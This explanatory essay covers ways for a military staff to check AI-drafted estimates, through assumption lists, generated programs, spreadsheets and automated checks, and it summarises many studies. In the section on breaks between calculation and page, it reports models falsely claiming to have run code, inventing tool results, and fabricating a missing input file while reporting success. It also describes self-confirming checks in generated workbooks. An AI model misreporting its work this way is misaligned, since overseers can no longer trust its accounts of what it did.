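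The researchers then built two tools on GPT-4 Turbo. Phasewise listed the model's assumptions about each relevant column of the data, then a plan, then the code for the whole task. Stepwise went through the task in small steps, each with its own assumptions and code. In both, the user could edit an assumption and have the model regenerate what followed. The researchers compared these tools with a chat tool resembling ChatGPT, which also listed assumptions but let the user change them only by typing another prompt. The experiment therefore compared assumptions the user could edit directly with ones the user could not, rather than stated assumptions with hidden ones.

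Eighteen people who knew Python well each did six tasks, two with each of three tools. The researchers altered the tasks and data until all three tools failed every time in ten trial runs. Each task had two problems that the model missed. In one task, the user asked for the most popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the model failed to remove dramas whose genre was "Unknown" and overlooked some absurdly high vote counts. Participants knew they were supposed to find mistakes. When they said they had finished, the experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if a problem remained.

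Participants rated verification as easier, and felt more in control, with both new tools than with the chat tool. The p-value for easier verification was 0.016 in both comparisons, which only just meets the threshold the researchers had set to allow for three comparisons. Participants also felt more overloaded with information with Phasewise.

Their success at finding errors was less clear. In 31 of the 108 task episodes, participants said they had finished while a problem remained. This happened 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with Phasewise and 8 times with Stepwise, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.606). Completion times did not differ significantly either. Participants eventually solved all but seven of the tasks, some with hints. Four of the failures were with Stepwise, two with Phasewise and one with the chat tool.

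With 18 people who each tried all three tools, the study can show that users notice a difference between them. It can also show that skilled analysts still miss many mistakes when they know they are looking for them. But it was too small to show whether the new tools reduce the misses. Each tool had 36 episodes, and the share with a missed problem was 36 per cent for the chat tool, 22 per cent for Stepwise and 28 per cent for the third tool. A rough calculation that treats the episodes as independent puts the difference between the chat tool and Stepwise somewhere between 35 percentage points in Stepwise's favour and 7 against it. If the true shares matched those observed, an experiment would need about 170 episodes per tool to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The result is therefore not evidence that editable assumptions don't work, and they may work rather well.

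The study has other limits that more participants would not have fixed. Every first answer was wrong, so the study could not measure false alarms, and someone who distrusted everything would have done well. The new tools also let people edit the code and ask side questions about the data, which they did 82 times. One participant found the "Unknown" genre through Phasewise's summary statistics and then corrected the assumption, so that correction was at least partly due to the statistics.

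Even so, one participant's remark gives a reason to make entries editable. With the fixed list, this person would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". A staff could encourage similar scrutiny with little effort by requiring an officer to accept, change or reject each important planning factor before the estimate goes forward.

### Later experiments

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer. The answers came from Magentic-UI, a system that looks things up in a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether its answers were right, with the panel for four tasks and without it for another four. Half the answers were wrong, so this experiment could count both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected.

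Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the panel (77.1 per cent) and 35 of 48 without it (72.9 per cent), a difference that means very little. They took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the panel, compared with 271 without it. When they missed a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the panel, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. One participant went through the plan, the requirements and the assumptions, found that they all made sense, and so accepted the answer.

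Many participants did the task again in the browser, which may have evened out the results. The researchers also wrote the panel's contents by hand from the system's own reasoning, so a panel filled in by a model might do worse. In an earlier, exploratory round, people caught 65 per cent of wrong answers with a simpler version of the panel, the highest rate of three designs, but they also took the longest with it.

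*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave people a more active task than reading someone else's list of assumptions. The 214 participants reviewed drafts that an AI had written from step-by-step plans, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed there, either by choosing from a short list or in their own words. Others had to say what would happen if a key step failed, some did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

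People who looked for assumptions gave more accurate feedback than those who answered the "what if" question, and they accepted fewer faulty drafts. They did not do significantly better than the control group on either measure, although the abstract says the exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In that analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45).

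The two analyses may conflict because of a coding error. The adjusted model also reverses a second result. In the raw data, people were less accurate on drafts with errors, but in the model they are more accurate on them. If the model counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones by mistake, correcting it would remove both reversals, and the adjusted result would favour the exercise. Until the researchers settle this, the experiment supports looking for assumptions over asking "what if", but it doesn't show that either is better than doing neither.

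### Assumptions missing from the list

All these designs require the model to list the assumptions its answer depends on, but it may well list the ones it can easily put into words instead. A model can write "assuming 4 gallons per soldier per day" without having used the 4 to get the 13,600, or it can use the 4 along with other assumptions it doesn't state.

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models. Every task had at least two assumptions that a reader could find only by inspecting the code, such as the format of the data or how to handle errors, and the average was 3.8. The paper's tool has the model write its assumptions in the same step as the code, which is convenient but relies on the model's own account of what it assumed.

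Sometimes a model identifies a problem in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on pictures paired with requests that had an unstated flaw, such as a reference to an object that wasn't there. GPT-4o identified the flaw in 40.9 per cent of cases in its written reasoning, but in only 17.7 per cent of its final answers. OpenAI's o3 had a gap of about 15 percentage points. A separate field for assumptions might recover some of these omissions. Open models often missed the flaw in their reasoning too, and no layout can display a flaw that the model hasn't written down. These models are now old, and current ones may identify and report more flaws.

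Some assumptions come from the source a model uses rather than from a choice it makes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe ticket prices that depended on whether the visitor lived in Washington State. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user was a resident for a children's museum that showed all its prices on one page, but a non-resident for an aquarium whose website had a box for residents to tick. A staff's model could similarly pick up a climate or vehicle type from a table's default settings.

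A reviewer can catch some missing numerical assumptions by recalculating the result from the list. If the list for the water estimate leaves out the reserve, the listed values give only 12,400 gallons, about 1,200 less than the stated total, which shows that the total includes something unlisted. A reviewer can also change an entry and have the model draft the estimate again. If the rate goes from 4 to 6 gallons and the requirement stays the same, the model did not use the entry. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that their model sometimes appeared to ignore the assumptions people had edited.

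Neither test reveals an assumption that has no number attached. For example, the water estimate also assumes that the water point has enough water, that the enemy doesn't interfere with the tankers, and that the battalion stays in one place.

### How people look for assumptions

Planners missed their own assumptions long before language models existed, and they developed procedures for finding them. James Dewar of RAND, an American policy research organisation, described the best known one in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a book that grew out of work for the US Army. The planner looks for the assumptions beneath a finished plan, including unstated ones, partly by asking what somebody would have to believe for each action to make sense. For example, sending tankers north every morning makes sense only if somebody believes the northern road will be open.

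Dewar then looks for assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the period the plan covers. For each of these assumptions, the planner chooses signposts, events that would show it is starting to fail. The planner also chooses shaping actions to keep it true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. For the northern road, flooding at the ford is a signpost, repairing the ford is a shaping action, and storing an extra day's water with the battalion is a hedging action.

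Dewar's procedure looks for assumptions by starting from what the plan does, rather than from what a model can report about its own draft. Anyone can follow the procedure without trusting the writer's account, so it suits machine-written estimates well. A second model could make the first pass, though it might miss the same assumptions as the first.

Intelligence analysts have a similar exercise, the key assumptions check. A group writes down its main judgement, lists the premises behind it, and asks why each premise must be true and under what conditions it would not be. A 2009 US government training manual illustrates the exercise with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators and the public were looking for a white man acting alone in a white van, but the killers were two black men in a blue Chevrolet.

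The example is persuasive, but it comes from a case whose answer everybody already knew. There is little evidence that the exercise improves analysis. Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed such techniques for RAND in 2016 and found that the American intelligence agencies had made little systematic effort to test them. In a small sample, reports written with the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than other reports, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their conclusions were right more often. Human analysts therefore have sensible procedures for finding assumptions, but no proven standard for judging a model's list.

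If a staff has time for only one such exercise, an officer could, before opening the model's list, write down the three or four assumptions they expect to matter. Any of these missing from the model's list is worth asking about. Nobody seems to have tested this on staff estimates, but it takes only a few minutes and doesn't rely on the model to report its own omissions.

### Estimates written as programs

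A more thorough way to state the assumptions is to make the estimate itself a list of them. QURI, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, released a tool called Squiggle AI in early 2025 that does this. The user types a question, and a language model writes a program in Squiggle, a small language for calculating with uncertain quantities. For the water estimate, the core of such a program might be:

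```
soldiers = 620
days = 5
rate = 4 to 6       // gallons per soldier per day
reserve = 1.1
water = soldiers * days * rate * reserve
```

In Squiggle, "4 to 6" means a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Squiggle uses this range to calculate a requirement of 13,640 to 20,460 gallons, also with 90 per cent confidence. It can also calculate that two lifts would be enough only about 36 per cent of the time. A reviewer who disagrees with the range can enter a different one and see the new result at once.

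In Squiggle AI, a language model drafts a program and corrects it until it runs. The model can then look for failed tests and suspicious results, adjust the estimates, and add explanatory notes. At release, a run took between 20 seconds and three minutes and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. One program estimated whether a small non-profit should pay for the messaging service Slack. It assumed that a searchable history would save each user between one and four hours a month, and it put the return at about ten times the cost of the subscription. A reader who thinks four hours is far too high can find that assumption in the code and change it.

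Writing the estimate as a program partly fixes the mismatch between the list of assumptions and the answer. In a prose estimate, the model generates both as text, and the figure may be unrelated to the list. A program computes the figure from the listed inputs, so changing an input that the formula uses changes the result. Assumptions built into the program's structure are still easy to miss. The five lines above assume that water use rises in proportion to the number of soldiers and that the vehicles need no water. Even when the formula is correct, a wrong input will produce a wrong figure.

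QURI warns users not to trust the default ranges or the key assumptions, because the language model tends to be overconfident and often leaves out important considerations. At release, QURI had no quantitative measure of how good the estimates were. It also found that long programs are hard to understand for anyone who didn't write them. A person who builds a model by hand at least understands it, but when a language model writes the program, there may be nobody who does.

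QURI recommends generating two to four versions of each estimate, since different runs often give very different results. Reviewers can use these differences to find figures that need checking, such as a daily rate of 4 gallons per soldier in one version and 6 in another. This takes only a few minutes. Agreement between versions is less informative, because they all come from the same model and may repeat the same figure from an outdated manual.

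## Computing the figures in code or a spreadsheet

Squiggle AI is one example of a broader approach in which a language model writes a calculation as a spreadsheet or short program, usually in Python, and ordinary software runs it. This makes the arithmetic reliable, but tests in medicine and finance suggest that most wrong figures come from other steps.

### From the source documents to the printed figure

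For the battalion's water estimate, the model extracts the inputs from the personnel report and the order, chooses a formula, and writes everything into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet shown here uses the same invented figures as before.

| Cell | Label | What the cell contains | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Soldiers | `620` | 620 |
| B3 | Days | `5` | 5 |
| B4 | Gallons per soldier per day | `4` | 4 |
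| B5 | Reserve | `10%` | 10% |
| B6 | Water required (gallons) | `=B2*B3*B4*(1+B5)` | 13,640 |
| B7 | Tankers | `4` | 4 |
| B8 | Gallons per tanker | `2000` | 2,000 |
| B9 | Lifts | `=ROUNDUP(B6/(B7*B8),0)` | 2 |

The spreadsheet program works out B6 and B9. The model reads the results and writes a sentence about them for the estimate.

A mistake can enter at every step except the calculation itself. The model might take the headcount from yesterday's report, or overlook 45 engineers who have joined the battalion for the week. It might choose a formula that leaves out the water the vehicles need, or choose the right formula and mistype it. If B6 multiplies by B3 twice and omits B4, the sheet gives 17,050 gallons, which looks as believable as the correct 13,640. Even when the sheet is right, the model might swap two digits and write 16,340 in the text, or call the five-day total a daily requirement.

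### Where the method came from

In 2022, when models were poor at arithmetic, two research groups proposed having the model write a program and a computer run it. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, showed a model a few worked examples with Python code in place of the arithmetic and no final answers. The model then wrote a program for a new problem, and Python ran it. On a standard set of school word problems, OpenAI's Codex solved 65.6 per cent when it wrote its reasoning and arithmetic in prose, and 72.0 per cent when it wrote a program.

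The difference was much larger with large numbers. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, the success rate fell to 23.1 per cent in prose but only to 61.2 per cent with programs. In 16 of the 25 questions they examined, the model's prose reasoning was nearly identical with and without the large numbers, so the model had usually set the problem up in the same way and then got the arithmetic wrong.

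Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had the same idea and tried it on financial questions as well as school mathematics. Models did about 12 per cent better on average when they wrote programs than when they reasoned in prose.

Models have become much better at arithmetic since then, and the main commercial ones can run code, so the gap has probably narrowed. The more durable result is that 28 per cent of the ordinary school problems still came out wrong when Python did the sums. If a program is based on a misreading of the question, its answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

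### Medical calculators

The best measurements of these leftover errors come from medicine. Doctors use published formulas to calculate kidney function or a risk score from a patient's record, much as a logistics officer calculates a water requirement from a personnel report. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 questions of this kind, covering 55 calculators. In each, the model must calculate one value from a patient note, and the notes average about 500 words.

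They sorted the wrong answers by the earliest mistake in each. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best model they tested, as shares of all its answers. In both columns, the model reasoned in prose and ran no code.

| Earliest mistake | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or scoring rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |
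| All wrong answers | 62% | 49% |

The worked example used the same calculator on another patient, so it showed the model the formula. Arithmetic errors then doubled, probably because they had been there all along. An answer with a wrong formula counts only as a formula error, even if the sums are wrong too. (GPT-4 also did the sorting, and a manual check of 200 cases found it right 89 per cent of the time.)

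In one of the arithmetic errors, the model used the right formula for a patient's LDL cholesterol and the right values from the note, but it wrote 215 − 10 − (385 / 5) = 142. A program would have returned the correct answer, 128. This would not have helped with the larger groups of errors, where the model scored a risk by the wrong rules or took a value from the wrong place.

Results with code fit this breakdown. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) gathers the published scores. GPT-4 rose from 37.9 to 48.5 per cent when it could run code. This gain of 10.6 points is close to the 8 per cent of answers that had failed on arithmetic alone. Claude Opus 4.5, a far newer model, reached only 61.3 per cent with Python and a long time to reason.

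Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's specification to the question, including its formula, scoring rules and units. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent on 1,100 questions. That is better than a strong model did with Python but no formula, although the scores come from slightly different versions of the test.

He also gave GPT-5.2-Thinking, which had search and other tools, 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong, and it solved 140 of them. From this he estimates the newer model's accuracy at 95 to 97 per cent. He assumes, without having tested it, that the newer model would also solve every question the weaker one had solved. Still, it seems likely that a recent model with the right formula and a way to run it gets most of these questions right.

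A staff should supply the formula and the planning factors instead of asking the model to recall them. Most staff calculations are standard, so an officer can build a spreadsheet for water requirements once, have a colleague inspect it, and let the model fill in only the input cells. The remaining errors are mostly wrong inputs, which a reviewer can find by checking the cells against the personnel report and the order.

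A mistake in a shared sheet goes into every estimate that uses it. Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code that had produced the benchmark's official answers and found over 20 errors. One calculator looked for an entry misspelled as "liver_diease", so it gave no points for liver disease to any patient who had it, and it raised no error message. Another used a conversion factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches where American guidance from 2022 gives 2.4. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and relied on language models for much of the audit, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain. The dataset had nonetheless appeared at a leading conference, and medical professionals had verified the values extracted from the notes, but checking those inputs did not expose the misspelling in the code.

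### Sheets built from scratch

When a calculation has no standard spreadsheet, staff may ask a model to build one. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 systems on 101 finance tasks of this kind. Each system combined a model with software that lets it work on files, and had to produce the whole workbook from the inputs and instructions. The hardest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours.

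The best system got the numbers right on 59 per cent of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45 per cent of the hard ones. This measure is strict because a workbook counts as right only if it answers every question correctly. One task had 130 questions, so well under half of the individual figures were wrong. The strict measure is still reasonable enough for a staff, since one wrong figure can spoil a plan.

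Poeltl and colleagues identified the main cause of the error in every workbook with a wrong answer. In 44 per cent, the system had misread the instructions, for example by paying employees their full monthly salary twice a month. In another 28 per cent it lacked professional judgement, as when it compared a profit that included other income with a budget figure that left it out. Technical failures, such as blank answer cells or formulas that broke when somebody recalculated the file, made up 15 per cent. A further 11 per cent came from building the model wrongly despite clear instructions, such as scheduling 45 loan payments instead of 46. The last 2 per cent were implausible results that a simple sense check would have caught. In one, the share of customers using a product grew past 100 per cent, and the estimated market came out about 50 times too large.

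Misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85 per cent of the faulty workbooks among the Claude and GPT systems, compared with 52 per cent among the weaker systems. The stronger systems made far fewer mistakes in building the workbook, but no fewer misreadings. So as models improve, a reviewer who mainly looks for broken formulas is likely to miss a growing share of the faults.

The hardest of these errors to see is a correct number that answers a different question. In a task about a company's accounts, seven systems reported the balance of its share capital, 933.6 million, when the question was how much cash had moved, which was 26.4 million. Similarly, a logistics officer might ask how much fuel a brigade will use tomorrow and get the amount it has in its tanks, and every spreadsheet cell behind that figure could be right. The reviewer has to reread the question to catch the error, which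 is easy to forget when the estimate shows only the answer.

### Breaks between the calculation and the page

Inspecting a calculation is useful only if that calculation produced the figure in the estimate. The most common problem is a hard-coded value, a number typed into a cell where a formula should be. *MBABench* (2026), the earlier version of the finance test, found that ChatGPT Pro and the add-ins that put Claude and ChatGPT inside Excel tended to hard-code values. The values were usually correct, and the systems had apparently calculated them elsewhere and entered only the results.

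Suppose B6 in the water sheet contains the typed number 13,640 instead of a formula. On the day of the review, all the figures agree. The next morning the battalion moves into the desert, and an officer changes B4 from 4 to 6. A formula in B6 would now give 20,460 gallons, and the sheet would show three lifts. But B6 stays at 13,640, so the formula in B9 still gives two lifts. In a headquarters that updates its estimates every day, this error may do more harm than a figure that was wrong from the start, because someone has already checked the sheet and trusts it.

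A milder form of this problem affected even the best work in *MBABench-2.0*. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in its Cowork product, was the only system to answer all 130 questions about the company's accounts correctly. But its workbook used fixed dates and a fixed ten-year period, and it broke when somebody changed key inputs substantially.

A more serious problem is a model claiming to have run a calculation that never took place. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported in 2025 that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the released version did have Python, so the same claim could be true in one product and false in another, and a reader could not tell which from the wording.

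Newer models invent tool results less often. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, summarised online in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model avoided inventing anything in 84.8 per cent of cases where a request needed a tool it did not have, compared with 26.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models had often written out fake tool requests together with fake results. This is a large improvement in one generation, but Mythos Preview still invented something in about one case in seven, at least on prompts designed to provoke the problem. The problem also persists in ordinary work. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a made-up verification among the failures from that model's testing.

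Models can invent inputs too. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes systems that, when they could not download a file, wrote one themselves, saved it under the expected name and reported success. In a headquarters, the file might be a table of consumption rates. A program could calculate a requirement from the invented rates without error and leave a complete record of its work, but the result would be worthless.

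Even a researcher may not know when a model has run code. Both models in Krohn-Grimberghe's test had access to Python, although he had not told them to use it. Without the formula, the older model did better than its successor. He suspected that it had been running code on some questions, but he could not say how often.

The software that runs the code, rather than the model, can record the program, its inputs, its output and the time of the run, and attach this record to the estimate. The reviewer then relies on the record instead of the model's account of its own work. The record should also show where each input file came from, because a file's presence shows only that something created it. Copying mistakes are even easier to prevent. The model can write "the battalion needs [B6] gallons", and ordinary software can insert the number from cell B6 when it prints the document.

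### How well people inspect a sheet

Someone still has to read the formulas, and people are only moderately good at finding errors in them. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, put eight errors into a spreadsheet and had 60 information systems students look for them. The students knew the purpose of the exercise, and Panko took care to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63 per cent of the errors. Participants in later laboratory experiments found about the same share, and people who inspect ordinary program code do no better.

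A reviewer who detects 63 per cent of errors will probably miss at least one when there are several. If each error had the same chance of being caught, and catching one didn't affect the others, the reviewer would find all eight only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.63⁸). In practice some errors are easy to find and some are very hard, so a second look by the same person may not help much.

More reviewers help. Panko's students then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83 per cent of the errors. If the three members had missed errors independently, they would together have found about 95 per cent (1 − 0.37³). The groups fell short of this because their members tended to miss the same errors, and they found no errors in the meetings that a member hadn't already found alone. Staff could therefore get most of the benefit by having two or three people inspect a sheet separately and combining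 their lists, without a meeting.

In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), Panko recommends inspecting the logic of each part of a sheet, which in practice means going through it cell by cell. This is feasible for the eight rows of the water sheet, but much less so for the workbooks that models build. Poeltl and colleagues found long nested formulas in the harder tasks, and the top-ranked system, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, filled even small workbooks with thousands of formula rows or columns that did nothing. Staff who want a sheet inspected have to ask for a small one, with one step per cell and a name for each input.

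People also make mistakes when they build spreadsheets. In laboratory studies with nearly a thousand participants, those who worked alone got about 4 per cent of the cells wrong. At that rate, a sheet with 20 formulas has about a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96²⁰). The case for inspecting sheets made by staff is therefore at least as strong as the case for inspecting machine-made ones.

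Researchers have built tools that break a machine-written calculation into pieces a person can follow. ColDeco, which Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues described in 2023, splits a generated spreadsheet formula into helper columns for the intermediate steps and picks out a few rows that behave differently from the rest. In the water sheet, a helper column would show the requirement before the reserve. Twenty-four people used ColDeco to judge whether generated formulas were right, and they liked having both features together. WaitGPT, a 2024 tool by Xie, Zheng and colleagues, diagrams what analysis code does to the data as the model writes the code, and the user can correct a step in the diagram. Twelve people tried it, and the researchers report that it helped them find errors. Both studies are too small to show how much such a tool would raise Panko's 63 per cent.

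### Checks a program can run by itself

It makes sense to have a program run every check that needs no judgement, because repetition doesn't make it less accurate. For the water sheet, these checks might be as follows.

| Check | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Do the units work out? | The formula leaves out the days, so the result is in gallons per day. | The rate is in litres, but its label says gallons. |
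| Is each input within its normal range? | The rate is 15, because somebody entered litres. | The rate is 4, but the battalion is in a desert. |
| Do the parts add up to the total? | The companies have 575 soldiers between them, not 620. | The attached engineers are missing from both lists. |
| Do the results change when the inputs do? | B6 contains a typed number. | The formula works but ignores the vehicles. |
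| Does the text match the sheet? | The text has 16,340, and B6 has 13,640. | The text calls the total a daily requirement. |

The recalculation check changes one input at a time, as the sensitivity analysis does, but the program looks for results that stay the same, since these may be hard-coded. It can also test exact relationships. For example, doubling the number of soldiers must double the water, and a rate of zero must give zero. Because B9 rounds up, the changes must be large enough to alter the rounded result. A reserve of 20 per cent adds no lift, so a crude check would wrongly report the lifts as hard-coded.

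Another simple program can list every cell that contains a typed number. In the water sheet, only the six input cells should be on the list. The program would also list a formula such as `=B2*B3*4.4`, where a reader would have trouble recognising the rate and the reserve in the constant 4.4.

Models often add checks to their own sheets, and these deserve little trust. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook in which GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. A similar check in the water sheet would divide 13,640 by the soldiers, the days and the reserve to confirm that the rate is 4, when 13,640 was calculated from that rate in the first place.

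Some workbooks show an overall "OK" even when a check is broken. In one workbook by xAI's Grok 4.6, a summary cell counted the checks marked "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. When a check itself broke, its cell contained an error code instead of "FAIL", so the count stayed at zero. Poeltl and colleagues found overall flags with this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks from several systems. A safer flag counts the checks that have passed and shows "OK" only if that count equals the total number of checks. Staff can also test their flags the way Panko tested his students, by putting a deliberate mistake into the sheet and seeing whether the "OK" disappears.

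Fixed rules cover only part of what a good reviewer looks for. Poeltl and colleagues graded the workbooks on 129 criteria, but fixed rules could check only 20 of them, and one of those required known correct answers, which a staff never has. They used a language model to judge the other 109, such as whether the row labels were clear. On 12 workbooks that experts had also graded, the model missed 11 per cent of the faults and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the points that were fine. That is good enough for a first pass, though the model was judging finished workbooks against detailed criteria and, for some of them, house rules that every system had received.

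The 4-gallon rate would pass every check in the table because it is a valid rate for a temperate climate. A small change to the sheet would make the mistake easier to see. The staff can list the approved rates by climate in a separate table, put the climate in its own cell, and have B4 look up the rate. The model or a clerk then enters "temperate" or "desert", and an officer who doesn't know whether 4 gallons is right can still see that "temperate" is wrong for the battalion's destination.

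## What checking costs: one fuel estimate in three forms

A staff that adopted all three designs would have to review a list of claims, a list of assumptions and a spreadsheet, with no extra time. Reviewers therefore have to decide which checks are worth making. A simple calculation shows how that decision works and what a new format has to change to help reviewers catch more errors.

### When a check is worth the time

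Each item in an estimate has some chance p of being wrong, and an error that survives causes a loss L. The reviewer recognises an error with probability d, the detection rate, and spends time worth w on the check. The check pays when

p × d × L > w.

Suppose a company of 14 tanks needs fuel for a day's move, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the draft uses the wrong consumption rate. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If nobody catches the error, the staff will need 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to sort out the consequences. A reviewer who looks up the rate recognises a wrong one 60 per cent of the time. The check therefore saves 0.10 × 0.60 × 1,200 = 72 minutes on average, so it is well worth doing if it takes 10 minutes. Checking the rounding of the total might take two minutes, but it saves less than one on average if the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent, the detection rate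 90 per cent and the loss 20 minutes.

A staff will rarely know these numbers, and nobody can express the harm of a stranded tank company in minutes. A sensitivity analysis at least gives a rough idea of L for each numerical entry, and the formula helps show the effect of changing the format.

A second check of the same item needs its own calculation. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI programs that pass work to each other, compares each level of checking with the one below it. If another 10 minutes of checking would raise the detection rate for the fuel rate from 60 to 70 per cent, the extra check saves only 0.10 × 0.10 × 1,200 = 12 minutes, barely more than the time it takes. The paper also points out that checking what one step receives from another cannot prevent a new mistake in the later step, so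 even a perfect check of the fuel rate won't help if the language model then copies the total wrongly.

A better format can reduce the checking time or raise the detection rate. If the estimate includes the rate and its source, looking up the rate might take three minutes instead of 10. Several staff sections read the same estimate, so each one that checks it saves that time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, whose authors structure an argument once while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

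But a list also has more items to read, and a tidy one may lead the reviewer to look less closely. In the fuel example, p × L is 120 minutes, so each percentage point of detection is worth 1.2 minutes. Saving seven minutes therefore offsets a fall in detection of about six points. If the loss were ten times as large, the same saving would offset little more than half a point. Saving time thus does little to make up for missing more of the errors that a staff most fears.

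The person who checks the estimate may also not be the one who bears the loss from an error. If a wrong fuel rate would give the reviewing officer only two hours of extra work, the check saves that officer 0.10 × 0.60 × 120 = 7.2 minutes on average. An officer who counted only their own time would do a three-minute check but skip a 10-minute one, even though it saves the whole staff 72 minutes.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict mathematically. In their model, a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and the employer has its own costs and benefits. They calculate the worker's benefit from checking as

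chance the AI is wrong × detection rate × (gain from a right result × chance the redone work is right − cost of redoing it) − cost of checking.

Unlike the simpler formula, this one accounts for the extra work that finding an error creates and the chance that the new version is also wrong. If redoing the fuel calculation takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, checking the rate saves the staff 63 minutes instead of 72, before subtracting the time the check takes.

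Huang and colleagues show that workers can rationally check too little even if they are unbiased and judge the AI's accuracy correctly. They also find that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to detect errors can change behaviour abruptly, such as from checking to accepting everything. If real officers behave at all like this, a modest reduction in checking time could have no effect on one officer and a large effect on another.

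### Whether people check more when it is cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people do weigh effort against benefit in this way, though not always consciously. Earlier experiments had found that explanations seldom stopped people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task.

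The researchers ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. People working alone in trial runs had been right 83.5 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

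In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion. In the smaller mazes, the path made no clear difference. The researchers had predicted no difference in the easiest mazes, because solving one takes little effort anyway, and they count the prediction as confirmed. But the result is so uncertain that the path could have helped or hurt there by nearly as much as it helped in the largest mazes.

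The most useful comparison for designing estimates is between two ways of presenting the same path. Some people saw the path highlighted, and others read it as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Those who read the list accepted more wrong answers and did no better than people who had no explanation. Both groups had the same information, so the difference must come from the effort of using it. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

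People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get the highlighted path. They gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These experiments support the theory, but the mazes made checking unusually easy. Every wrong answer came with a visible break in a wall, whereas a reviewer cannot recognise a wrong fuel rate without knowledge of tanks or a source to compare it with.

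### What an explanation has to allow

The central claim of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld count it as a success when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They list 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five. The person and the AI together did better in all five. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did just as well without the explanations.

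The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies and finds a less absolute pattern. Explanations added little to what people already knew when they judged whether a review was positive, but reliably improved their decisions when they looked for deception.

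Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is slow to find but quick to check. The highlighted path is one example, because a person can follow it to the exit even if the AI found the exit another way. Similarly, a fuel spreadsheet is useful even if the language model guessed the total first and wrote the formulas afterwards, as long as the formulas produce the total.

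Some explanations can prove an answer right but can't prove it wrong. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path is invalid, but the maze may still have a valid one. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where a person has to find the nearest one. They suggest that drawing only the path to the AI's choice would help little, but drawing the shortest path to every exit would let the person compare them. Likewise, a commander needs a fuel estimate for each route to know which one uses the least fuel.

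### Later tests

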